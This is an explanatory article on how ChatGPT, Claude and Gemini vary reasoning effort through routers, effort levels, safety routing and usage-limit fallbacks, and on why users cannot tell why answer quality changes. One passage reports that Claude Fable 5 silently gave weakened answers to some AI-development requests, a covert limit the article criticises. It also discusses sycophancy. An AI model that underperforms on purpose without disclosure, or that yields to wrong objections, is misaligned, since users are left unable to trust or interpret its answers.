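# Variable reasoning effort in AI assistants and behavior that users cannot trace to a cause

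## Where the amount of reasoning is decided

Variable reasoning effort means that an AI assistant does far more intermediate work on some messages than on others. By late 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all work this way. Sometimes the user chooses the amount, but often a default setting, routing software or the model itself determines it, and the user cannot see the choice. The same assistant can therefore give a careful answer and then a careless one an hour later, with nothing in the conversation to explain the difference.

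### Reasoning tokens and what they cost

A language model writes its output one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. A conventional model begins its answer straight away, while a reasoning model first writes out some working. In this working, it may break the question into parts, try an approach, correct mistakes and go back. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, bases the definition entirely on this intermediate trace and warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. The tokens in the working are called reasoning tokens, and their number is the reasoning length of the answer. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem.

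Users rarely see the reasoning text. OpenAI withholds it from developers, and Google and Anthropic generally send back a summary at most. Users still have to wait while the model produces it, and developers pay for it, since all three companies charge for hidden tokens as well as visible ones. In a sample bill from Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, reasoning accounts for 312 of a response's 348 output tokens, which leaves about 36 for the visible answer. Easy questions can also use many reasoning tokens. In two sample runs in Google Cloud's *Thinking*, Gemini 2.5 Flash used 908 and 885 reasoning tokens to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0, a school exercise that takes one line of working.

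Subscribers to a chat product pay a flat fee, so the provider bears the cost of long reasoning and limits how much they can use. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, a standard seat includes virtually unlimited chat in the fast Instant mode but only 15 messages a month to the Pro models. Google measures usage of the Gemini app by the computing it takes, and extended thinking uses up the allowance faster.

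Extra tokens do not always improve the answer much, either. Anthropic's developer guide *Effort* recommends starting Claude Fable 5.2 at the "high" setting, because most of the gain in capability is already present there. The top setting is slower and more expensive than the one below it, often for only a small gain. Providers are interested in varying the amount because using the maximum for every message would cost them a lot without improving the answers, while using the minimum would lead to failures on hard messages.

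### Effort levels and thinking budgets

An effort level is a named setting that influences how much a model reasons. Claude has five: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic calls the level "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still reasons about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at high effort.

The level also affects more than reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Code effort level and model selection* explained in July 2026 that in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, the level governs how many files Claude reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. Anthropic warns that at low effort, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check in long agent prompts, any of which would look like carelessness to a user.

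A thinking budget caps the number of reasoning tokens for one answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, accepts caps from 128 to 32,768 tokens. If the developer sets no cap, the model controls its own reasoning length, up to 8,192 tokens. The cap is not strict, and Google Cloud cautions that the actual count can vary. Google switched to named levels with Gemini 3, and Anthropic now treats the budget as a legacy control. Both companies have thus moved from a number that customers could check against their bill to named levels that the provider defines.

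An answer's mode is the combination of model and effort level that produced it. Two answers from the same product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, may come from quite different modes.

### One message, six places

Six things can set the amount of reasoning, roughly in this order: the user's choice, the product default, a router, the server's translation of a label into a value, the model's own decision, and a fallback. No company documents all six for a single product, so the example here is a hypothetical assistant that combines parts of several real ones. An office manager uploads a forty-page lease and asks whether the firm can leave in March without a penalty. A clause on page 6 allows it, but a condition on page 31 removes that right if any rent is overdue, and the firm has overdue rent.

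The office manager could start by choosing a reasoning level but, like many people, changes no settings. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed five levels: Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. The choice depends on the subscription. The Plus plan includes neither Extra High nor Pro, and free users have only a Think option, which runs on the cheapest model of the older GPT-5.6 family. In some products, the wording of a message can also affect how much the model reasons. Anthropic tells developers that adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message encourages Claude to reason on that turn. Such wording may have less effect in ChatGPT. An October 2026 version of *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* told Plus and Pro subscribers that asking for harder thinking would not switch the level.

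So the product default applies, which in this imaginary assistant is Instant. Defaults differ between models of the same company and change between versions. Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, so a developer who moves up from Claude Opus 5 without setting a level gets one level less than before. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists defaults of high for Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium for Gemini 3.8 Flash and minimal for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An app can also stop showing its default. In July 2026 the Gemini app stopped listing its "Standard" thinking level and kept only the "Extended thinking" option, as 9to5Google reported in *Gemini app simplifies thinking level picker*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* notes that the model behind the Instant label can also change as newer models roll out, even though the label stays the same.

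The next component is the router, which reads a message and chooses which model or mode will answer it. In ChatGPT Business, for example, ChatGPT can currently add reasoning automatically while the user has Instant selected, and a setting named "Higher intelligence" controls whether it does. OpenAI says this may use up the reasoning allowance even though Instant remains selected. In Enterprise workspaces, an administrator may control this setting. If the router passes the lease question to a reasoning model at medium effort, the menu on the manager's screen still reads "Instant".

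The server has to turn a setting such as "medium" into something the model can act on. On Claude, the software writes the effort value into the prompt, next to the user's message. Training, discussed later, teaches the model to respond to that value. Anthropic warns that the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5.

Effort settings translate less precisely between companies. Google's *OpenAI compatibility* gives its rules for converting OpenAI's effort labels into Gemini settings. Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to many providers, has its own rule for Gemini 3 models, which keeps "low" as low and changes every other level to high.

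| Label in the request | Gemini 2.5, via Google | Gemini 3 Flash, via Google | Gemini 4 Argon, via Google | Gemini 3 models, via Vercel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimal | 1,024 tokens | minimal | low | high |
| low | 1,024 tokens | low | low | low |
| medium | 8,192 tokens | medium | medium | high |
| high | 24,576 tokens | high | high | high |

A developer who requests "minimal" reasoning from a Gemini 3 model through Vercel's shared setting therefore gets more reasoning than one who requests "low". If the manager's assistant connects to its model through such an intermediary, the intermediary may change "medium" to "high".

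Claude now uses adaptive thinking, in which the model itself decides, turn by turn, how long to reason. At high effort it almost always reasons before answering; at medium it may skip reasoning for simple queries; at low it skips reasoning for simple tasks. One conversation can contain turns with reasoning and turns without. Google and OpenAI describe similar behavior in their own models, with the amount of reasoning depending on the complexity of the request. The weakness is that the model must judge the difficulty before doing the work. For example, a yes-or-no question about a lease looks like a lookup, and if the model treats it as one, it finds the clause on page 6 and answers yes without reasoning further.

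Finally, a fallback can override all the earlier choices by switching to another model when the user has reached a usage limit or a safety filter has intervened. On ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan, a user who exhausts the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, which is an older model at a lower level. According to 9to5Google, Google has said that the Gemini app keeps a user's chosen model until the user changes it or hits a cap that triggers a lighter one. Anthropic lets developers send a request to another model when the safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 decline it. If the office manager's message crosses a limit, a lighter model reads the lease, with its own default level and its own definition of "medium."

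### The attribution problem

Suppose the manager gets a confident yes, asks again the next day, and gets a no that cites page 31. Attribution means working out which cause explains an answer. What the assistant writes depends on at least six things:

answer = f(prompt, context, system prompt, model, effort, chance)

The context is the earlier conversation and any files. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the company or a developer places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. Answers also depend on chance, because the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and the software draws from them at random, so identical inputs can lead to different answers. The user sees the prompt, the answer and some of the context, but mostly can't see the other causes.

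The causes also tend to change together. A fallback changes the model and the effort at once. Where a router is in use, rewording a question may change the effort as well as the prompt, so a user who rewords it to test only the wording may not be able to isolate its effect. Even developers with full control of the settings have this problem to a degree, because Anthropic automatically includes a specialized system prompt whenever thinking is active.

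Two answers give only weak evidence that effort changed, as an invented example shows. Suppose the assistant gets the lease question right 90% of the time at high effort and 70% of the time at low effort. It answers correctly the first time and wrongly the second. If effort dropped from high to low between the two answers, the chance of that sequence was 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. If effort was low both times, the chance was 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. High effort both times gives 9%, and a rise from low to high gives 7%. A user who thought the four histories equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of a drop at about 42%, up from 25%, and that of constant low effort at about 33%. It is reasonable to suspect a drop, but more likely than not that effort didn't drop.

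All three companies report to developers the number of reasoning tokens used for each response, so developers have more information than people using a chat window. But developers cannot determine the cause from the count alone. A low count could result from a low effort level, or from a high effort level on a question the model treated as easy.

### Reliability, sycophancy and stubbornness

Reliability is how often a system answers correctly when asked the same or an equivalent question repeatedly. In the invented example, it is 90% in one mode and 70% in the other. If messages split evenly between the modes, the assistant's overall reliability is 80%, which doesn't match its reliability in either mode.

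Two further terms describe what happens when the user pushes back. Sycophancy is giving way to a user's stated view or pressure when the evidence does not support it. Stubbornness is keeping to an answer or habit when a correct objection or an explicit instruction calls for a change. For objections, whether yielding is a fault depends on who is right:

| | The model yields | The model holds |
|---|---|---|
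| The user's objection is right | Justified correction | Stubbornness |
| The user's objection is wrong | Sycophancy | Justified firmness |

A test that covers only one row can mislead, because a model can avoid stubbornness by yielding to every objection, or sycophancy by yielding to none. If a company retrains a model that yielded to 80% of right and wrong objections alike so that it yields to 50% of each, the model becomes less sycophantic and more stubborn, but no better at telling right objections from wrong ones. The more useful measure is the difference between how often the model yields to right objections and how often it yields to wrong ones, which in this example is zero both before and after retraining.

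The office manager is in a harder position than a tester, who knows the correct answer in advance. If the manager objects to the first reply and the assistant reverses itself, the manager sees much the same thing, an apology and a new answer, whether the correction is justified or sycophantic. The assistant may have reasoned for longer and taken page 31 into account, or it may have used a quicker mode and gone along with the complaint.

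## ChatGPT's automatic router, August 2025 to 2026

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router that decided, for each message, whether ChatGPT would reason before answering. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI had removed this automatic switching from its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Between those dates, it changed the controls, or what the settings meant, about ten times. A subscriber who never touched a setting could therefore get several amounts of reasoning for the same kind of question over that period.

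### How the router chose

The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's document on the models' design and safety testing, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them in real time. The fast model succeeded GPT-4o and the reasoning model succeeded o3. Before GPT-5, users chose between GPT-4o and o3 from a menu.

The router used the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the task needed tools, and any explicit statement of intent, for which OpenAI gave the example "think hard about this". PYMNTS's *5 Ways OpenAI’s GPT-5 Is Supercharging ChatGPT for Users* reports that Elaine Ya Le, an OpenAI researcher, told Reddit users in a question-and-answer session that adding "think hard" to a prompt would trigger reasoning. Users could therefore influence the router through their wording, but the router had to estimate complexity.

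OpenAI kept training the router on data from real use: when people switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. Suppose someone asks a tax question, gets a quick wrong answer, and runs the question again with the reasoning model. That switch is evidence that the question needed reasoning, and training can teach the router to send similar questions to the reasoning model. If the person believes the wrong answer, they don't switch, and the preference data may count the answer as a success. Measuring correctness can catch such mistakes, but only when there is a correct answer to compare with. A router trained this way probably improves fastest on the mistakes users notice, which are not the most harmful ones.

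OpenAI gave developers direct access to the reasoning model and two smaller versions of it, so they did not have to use the router. A developer who praised "GPT-5" after using it in their own software and a ChatGPT user who complained about "GPT-5" could easily have been talking about different models. OpenAI treated the arrangement as temporary and planned to merge the fast and reasoning models into one "in the near future".

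### The launch and the return of manual choice

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduced GPT-5 as "a single auto-switching system" and the new default for all logged-in users. Paying subscribers could still select GPT-5 Thinking manually, but OpenAI removed GPT-4o from their menu without warning.

Users reacted badly over the first weekend. Goldman (2025), in the Fortune article *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, described people mourning models they had used as therapists, friends and romantic partners, while developers complained of worse performance. Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was one model, and some suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them. Within days, OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing, so users' early judgments of GPT-5 may have reflected that fault.

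It is unclear how much of the anger was due to the router. William Falcon, who runs the AI platform Lightning AI, told Goldman that the real trouble was that GPT-5, unlike each earlier GPT, was not a massive jump. Users had also found GPT-5 too reserved and professional, so OpenAI made its default personality warmer on August 15. The model, its tone, the routing and the usage limits had all changed in the same week, so a user who found ChatGPT worse had at least four possible explanations and no good way to tell which applied.

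The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported that some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to save money by steering expensive requests to cheaper models. The suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI had at first sharply cut paying customers' allowance of reasoning requests. It later raised the allowance to 3,000 GPT-5 Thinking messages a week, an increase it called temporary.

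On August 12, five days after the launch, OpenAI restored manual selection. Users could set GPT-5 to Auto, which kept the router, or to Fast or Thinking, which bypassed it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, expected that "most users will want Auto". GPT-4o returned to the menu for all paying users, and a new setting brought back several other old models. OpenAI also added a label that showed which model had written an answer when a user held the pointer over the Regenerate button. This helped users trace an answer to a model, but only after they had received it and only if they knew where to point. The Decoder was unimpressed by the overall result, remarking that complexity can only be shifted and that users now had to compensate when the router failed.

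Soon the model's name alone no longer identified the mode. On September 17 OpenAI added a thinking-time control to GPT-5 Thinking, saying that some users found the answers too slow. Plus and Business subscribers could choose Standard or Extended, and Pro subscribers could also choose Light or Heavy. Standard became the default for everyone. The old default on Plus was Extended, so a Plus subscriber who ignored the announcement got less reasoning from that day on under the same model name. For the first weeks the control was available only on the website, and a choice made there did not carry over to the phone app.

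GPT-5.1 was released on November 12. Its Instant model, the successor to Fast, did some light reasoning on harder questions, so the name "Instant" no longer implied that an answer involved no reasoning. Its Thinking model matched its reasoning time more closely to the task than before. Under Auto, the router selected a model and the model then adjusted how much it reasoned, so a careless answer could come from either step.

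### The December 2025 rollback

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a plan that cost about $5 a month. Their messages went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they picked Thinking from the tools menu. OpenAI announced the change at the end of its GPT-5.2 release note, where WIRED magazine spotted it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

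Shortly after the launch, Altman had said that the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Plus subscribers could also choose the reasoning model themselves, so some of their increase may have come from curiosity about a new release. The numbers are OpenAI's own and describe only the first days. Still, they are evidence against the August theory that the router existed to keep people away from expensive models, because the use of reasoning models rose overall in both groups. A heavy user who had previously picked o3 for everything could still have ended up with less reasoning, and would have been among the most likely to complain.

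OpenAI's stated reason for the rollback was "to maximize choice". It told WIRED that, according to user feedback, people on the Free and Go plans preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved. Two other explanations circulated:

| Explanation | Who gave it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Choice, and a preference for standard chat | OpenAI | The company's account of its user feedback |
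| The router reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day | An unnamed source, in The Decoder's account | Reasoning can take minutes, and people did not wait |
| Reasoning models cost too much to run for free users | Gizmodo and The Decoder | Inference from OpenAI's costs |

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* called the change a cost-saving measure and supposed that OpenAI was counting on free users not to check which model they were using. This is a guess about motive, but a reasonable one, because a rise from under 1% to 7% means that free users were using the costlier models at least seven times as much.

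The explanations are compatible. If people left because answers took minutes, then "users prefer the standard chat" and "the router hurt daily use" describe the same fact, and saving money would have made the decision easier. OpenAI had already added an "Answer now" button, which cuts the reasoning short and produces an immediate reply, and this also suggests that waiting was a problem for users.

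"Choice" is the weakest of the stated reasons for the rollback. OpenAI wrote that free users could "still" choose Thinking, so they already had the manual option, and the change only took another option away. A switch for turning the router on or off would have left them with more choice, and paying subscribers got one three months later. The rollback did make ChatGPT more predictable for free users. They could now count on a quick answer by default, and those who knew about Thinking knew they had to select it for a careful one. The rollback also stopped the router from transferring distressed conversations to other models.

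### From a router to a slider

Paying subscribers kept automatic switching for nine more months, during which OpenAI made it steadily less visible. Choosing a level by hand did not fix the amount of reasoning either. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking on January 10 because users preferred faster responses. It mistakenly shortened Extended at the same time. It made another small cut to Standard on February 3 and restored Extended on February 4.

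For 25 days, people who had asked for longer reasoning got less of it than the same setting had given them before. The setting's name in the menu stayed the same, and OpenAI explained the January change in the entry for February 4. A subscriber who noticed in mid-January that answers had become less thorough would have been right but would have had no evidence to cite. OpenAI also said that it periodically adjusts default thinking times based on ongoing experiments, and that thinking times are not comparable between models.

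In March 2026 the model menu shrank to Instant, Thinking and, on some plans, Pro. Auto became a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking", under a Configure button. The setting was on for anyone whose last chat had used Auto. TechRadar described it as on by default, which was roughly true for people who had never switched away from Auto. A subscriber could now see "Instant" in the menu and still get an answer from Thinking. The switch could be hard to notice, because ChatGPT did not always display a reasoning trace when it moved a message from Instant to Thinking and the reasoning was brief.

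Two employees at different firms might also have both used Auto and reached models of different strength. When GPT-5.4 mini came out that same month, Enterprise customers kept an option to make it the default for Auto routing.

From late April, people on the website could choose the model and its effort in the message box. In June, the phone apps began letting paying users hold down the send button to pick a model for one message without changing their usual one. Then, on June 10, OpenAI replaced the model names in the Plus and Pro menus with levels. Thinking Standard became Medium, Thinking Extended became High and Thinking Heavy became Extra High, while Light was removed. Automatic switching remained as an option that let Instant move up to Medium when a question required it. It could not switch to High, so users who wanted that level for a difficult question had to select it themselves.

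On August 6, 2026, OpenAI largely carried out the merger it had promised in the system card. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would produce both instant and reasoned answers for Plus and Pro subscribers, who would set the amount of thought with a slider. OpenAI wanted more effort to feel like extra time on the same answer, and no longer like "a different model with its own tone or style". Free users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a Think button for harder questions.

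Under the 2025 router, a switch to reasoning could change the assistant's voice. Some users disliked this, but it hinted that a switch had happened. After the merger, one model serves every level, so the tone should stay constant while the amount of reasoning varies. This makes the product more pleasant and removes one source of confusion, but users also lose a clue that the amount of reasoning has changed.

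Five weeks later, on September 14, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users worldwide. This time it gave no reason in the release note. A slider beside every message makes a router less necessary, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the two had coexisted since August.

### What is still automatic

In early December 2026 the answer depends on the plan:

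| Plan | Does Instant add reasoning by itself? | How to ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No, since December 2025 | The Think button |
| Plus | No, since September 2026 | Medium or High |
| Pro | No, since September 2026 | Medium, High, Extra High or Pro |
| Business | Yes, unless someone turns off "Higher intelligence" | Medium, High, Extra High or Pro |
| Enterprise and Edu | No, except in workspaces set up for specialized medical routing | The levels that the workspace allows |

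Business handles "Instant" differently from the other plans. A person with a Plus subscription at home and a Business account at work can send the same question to "Instant" from both and have reasoning added only at work. Enterprise and Edu used to resemble Business, and an earlier version of their help page included directions to the administrator controls for automatic routing. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, automatic switching is now limited to the medical exception, though older models in those workspaces may still reroute some requests, such as those about personal finance.

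Typing "think hard" no longer raises the reasoning level on Plus and Pro either. People who picked up the habit may well keep doing it, and little in the reply would show them that the level hasn't changed.

Several automatic steps remain on all or nearly all plans. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety or when an allowance runs out. It also moves subscribers who have selected "Latest" to each new model when OpenAI releases it, as happened with GPT-6 in October and later with GPT-6.2, but keeps those who chose GPT-5.6 Sol on that model. Since October, GPT-6 can start its answer while it is still thinking or using tools and add further findings afterwards. The start of such a reply may rest on less work than the end, so a reader who stops early may in effect get a lower-effort answer.

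### The argument over routing

The argument for a router is that most people never choose a model. Altman called the old menu a "very confusing mess" in a briefing before the launch. The Decoder argued that most users do not know there are different models, and that those who do often cannot tell which one suits their question. Altman's figure of under 1% fits this, but some people may have known about reasoning and not wanted to wait for it. The reported fall in daily use suggests that this group was not small.

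Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign whose group studies routing, told Goldman that routing also lets a company keep using older models for questions whose answers do not change, and so get more out of what it spent on training them. He also thought that single models were reaching a plateau, a claim that now looks wrong. Robert Nishihara of Anyscale, which makes software for running AI systems, pointed out that a company can upgrade one model in a routed system without retraining the rest.

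Critics, however, held that a router takes control away from users and makes the product unpredictable. Anand Chowdhary, co-founder of the sales software firm FirstQuadrant, said that good routing "feels like magic" but that when it misses, "it feels broken". You, who favored routing, suspected that GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, which caused small contradictions in the combined answer. He could not confirm this, and OpenAI's description of the router mentions only a choice between models. He argued more generally, and more convincingly, that a smaller model may know less, but a user should not get inconsistent answers because the router picked it.

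Some invented numbers show how both sides can be right. If 100 of every 1,000 messages need reasoning and users select it for only 10 messages, at least 90 of the hard ones get a quick answer. A router that sends 80 of the 100 hard messages and 5% of the 900 easy ones, or 45, to the reasoning model raises the number of hard messages that get reasoning from at most 10 to 80. But 45 of the 125 slow answers, or 36%, are unnecessarily slow, and people notice the wait. The remaining 20 hard messages get a quick answer with no warning. A user who picks Instant manually at least knows that the answer was a quick one, but with a router the same user may assume that a hard question triggered reasoning and trust the answer more than it deserves.

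So a router can raise the average quality of answers and still leave people worse at judging any single one. How much that matters depends on what they use the answers for. An occasional poor answer does little harm to someone settling a bet about football. The office manager with the lease would do better with a fixed level of reasoning effort, but only if the manager knows to raise it. Relying on users to do this is the greatest weakness of manual control, because most free users will never press Think if habits have not changed much since the summer of 2025.

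How much they lose by this depends on how good the quick answers are, and these have improved. In OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, GPT-5.6 Luna, the free model, gave about 62% fewer answers containing a factual mistake than GPT-5.5 Instant. The announcement doesn't include Luna's thinking level for this test, so some of the gain could come from longer reasoning, which free users get only by pressing the button.

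## Switches triggered by sensitive topics and usage limits

OpenAI built ChatGPT's router to match the amount of reasoning to the difficulty of a message. Assistants also change mode for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as when a message touches on a sensitive topic or the user reaches a usage limit. As a result, two equally easy questions can go to different models, and a hard question can go to a weaker model.

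### ChatGPT's safety routing

On September 2, 2025, less than a month after launching GPT-5, OpenAI announced a second use for the router in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The company said it would soon send conversations showing signs of "acute distress" to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI had trained its reasoning models to think through its safety guidelines before answering, and its tests showed that they followed those guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

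Users noticed the switching before OpenAI announced it. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's self-published investigation (lex-au, 2025), dates the discovery to September 27. It reports that prompts meant for GPT-5 Auto went to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system and that messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" might go to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that each switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

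As The Decoder pointed out, this was broader than the "acute distress" of the earlier announcement. Someone writing a eulogy is dealing with an emotional topic but may not be in distress. Suppose this person has selected GPT-4o, and the first three messages, about structure and length, get its usual warm replies. The fourth mentions not having slept since the funeral, and a different model answers in a more formal tone. The fifth asks for a shorter opening, and the warm tone returns. Because GPT-4o was selected throughout, the writer might well conclude that they had said something wrong or that OpenAI had tampered with the model.

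Asking ChatGPT which model is active doesn't help users much in detecting a switch. Routing works message by message, so the question, which has no emotional content, may go to the default model. Even if that model identifies itself correctly, the user could wrongly conclude that it also wrote the previous answer. Models may also misreport their own identity, and users have to suspect a switch before they think of asking.

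Many users objected, especially paying ones. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they had no way to disable the routing and could not easily tell when it happened. One called the model menu "basically UI theater" and wrote that adults deserve to choose the model that suits them.

Switching models secretly is harder to defend than switching them without giving users a choice. A person in crisis is unlikely to open a menu and look for a safer model, so a safeguard that depended on the user's choice would do little good. But a label naming the model under each reply would have let other users see that the model had changed, although a label that mentioned safety might have put off someone in distress.

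On October 3, a month after the announcement, OpenAI updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and reported that it now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI then began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning, so the same message from a distressed user could trigger long reasoning in September and a quick answer in October. By OpenAI's own measure, better training of the fast model had worked as well as extra reasoning, which weakens the original case for sending these messages to a slower model.

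Safety switching continues, but the eulogy writer's GPT-4o is no longer an option, because OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Claude Fable 5 and the fallback to Opus

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, as its most capable model for general use. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screened each request for signs of misuse. If they flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's output to train a competing one), Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. At launch, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened and said that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

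Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too. At first they blocked almost all biology questions, so someone asking about a blood test could get an answer from the older model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justified this by saying it allowed the model to be released weeks or months earlier. The update it announced on August 7 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. By then, flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5.

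According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The menu stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Developers who use the model through their own software get a refusal with a stated reason unless they have set up a fallback.

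This is much better notice than ChatGPT gave in September 2025, but users can still misread what happened. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and the assistant's memory of earlier chats. If someone uploads a folder of documents and asks for a summary, a page they have never opened may cause the switch, and they may blame their own wording. The switch also lasts, so a person who returns to the conversation the next day and overlooks the label may take several mediocre answers from Opus as evidence that Fable has got worse.

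One safeguard was hidden from users at first. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card disclosed that Fable would give weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fable still wrote these answers itself, so a label naming the model would have been accurate but would not have revealed the limit. A researcher who received a poor answer about training infrastructure would naturally have blamed the difficulty of the question or a gap in the model's knowledge.

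After a day of angry reactions from researchers and developers, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible and send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives. This is a serious argument for secrecy, since a visible safeguard gives an attacker feedback. But an invisible safeguard saves the company time while leaving honest users unable to interpret a bad answer, and Anthropic itself called this "the wrong tradeoff".

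### How testers counted the fallback answers

Professional testers also had trouble telling which model had done the work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, they had to search the logs because Claude Code recorded a switch in a separate log entry and not in the text of the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% for tasks that involved a switch to Opus.

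Testers also have to decide how to score a blocked request. The testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable got 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, when answers from Opus were credited, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The firm's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of its other questions set off the classifiers.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 because of US export controls and brought it back on July 1 with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Mercor, a company that had tested the June version, repeated its tests and published the scores in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

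| Test | June score | Score after the July return |
|---|---|---|
| Software integration | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| Debugging from production data | 69.7 | 50.3 |
| Both software tests combined | about 65 | 54.8 |
| Professional-services tasks | 43.6 | 43.3 |

Mercor found that almost all of the drop in Fable's scores was in debugging, where Anthropic had said the classifier would make more mistakes. The professional-services score hardly changed. If Fable itself had become less capable, its scores should have fallen on all kinds of work.

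The scoring rule can make a drop like this look much larger. Suppose Fable solves 80% of the tasks in a debugging test. A new classifier then blocks half of the tasks, and Fable still solves 80% of the rest. If the tester counts blocked tasks as failures, the score falls to 40%. If the tester instead counts Opus's answers to the blocked tasks, and Opus solves half of them, the score is 65%.

The lower score reflects what a developer without a fallback would experience. Someone using Claude Code would get an answer from Opus, which may be worse than one from Fable but is much better than no answer. The lower score does not prove that Anthropic had weakened the model itself, although a developer whose debugging requests kept going to Opus had good reason to complain.

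Conclusions drawn from the July version may also be out of date. Anthropic adjusted the safety interventions again with Fable 5.1 on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A day later, *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reported that the new version had succeeded in 58 of 63 runs on programming tasks and that "it does security work now". Anthropic still tells users to expect frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity work. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can now also hand flagged requests to a less capable model, with the same notice and label.

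### Smaller models at the usage limit

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who ran out of messages for o3 or o4-mini saw a pop-up and, according to OpenAI at the time, could no longer select the model. With GPT-5, OpenAI began switching users who reached a limit to a "mini" version of the model they were using, which was smaller and cheaper to run. They could continue the conversation, but they could now receive weaker answers without having chosen a weaker model.

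From March 18, 2026, GPT-5.4 mini was the fallback for paying subscribers who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Free and Go users got the same model as an upgrade when they chose "Thinking". Paying subscribers could not select it in the model menu, so they had no easy way to try it beforehand and learn to recognize its answers.

The fast models also had hidden fallbacks, which OpenAI replaced from time to time. Devicebase's *GPT-5.3 Instant mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reproduces an April note in which OpenAI introduced a new fallback for GPT-5.3 Instant and explained that it would not appear in the menu because it was a fallback. Collab365's *OpenAI swaps hidden fallback model in ChatGPT* dates the next replacement to July 6 and adds that heavy users had already noticed answer quality dropping "without warning" once they reached their limits. The new fallback was reportedly less repetitive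 and made fewer factual errors, so the drop became smaller but did not disappear.

For part of 2026, OpenAI allowed Plus and Go subscribers 160 messages with GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which a mini version answered until the limit reset. An accountant who started on a client's books at nine might send the 160th message at eleven. If the three hours ran from the first message, the mini version would give the accountant less careful answers until the full model returned at noon.

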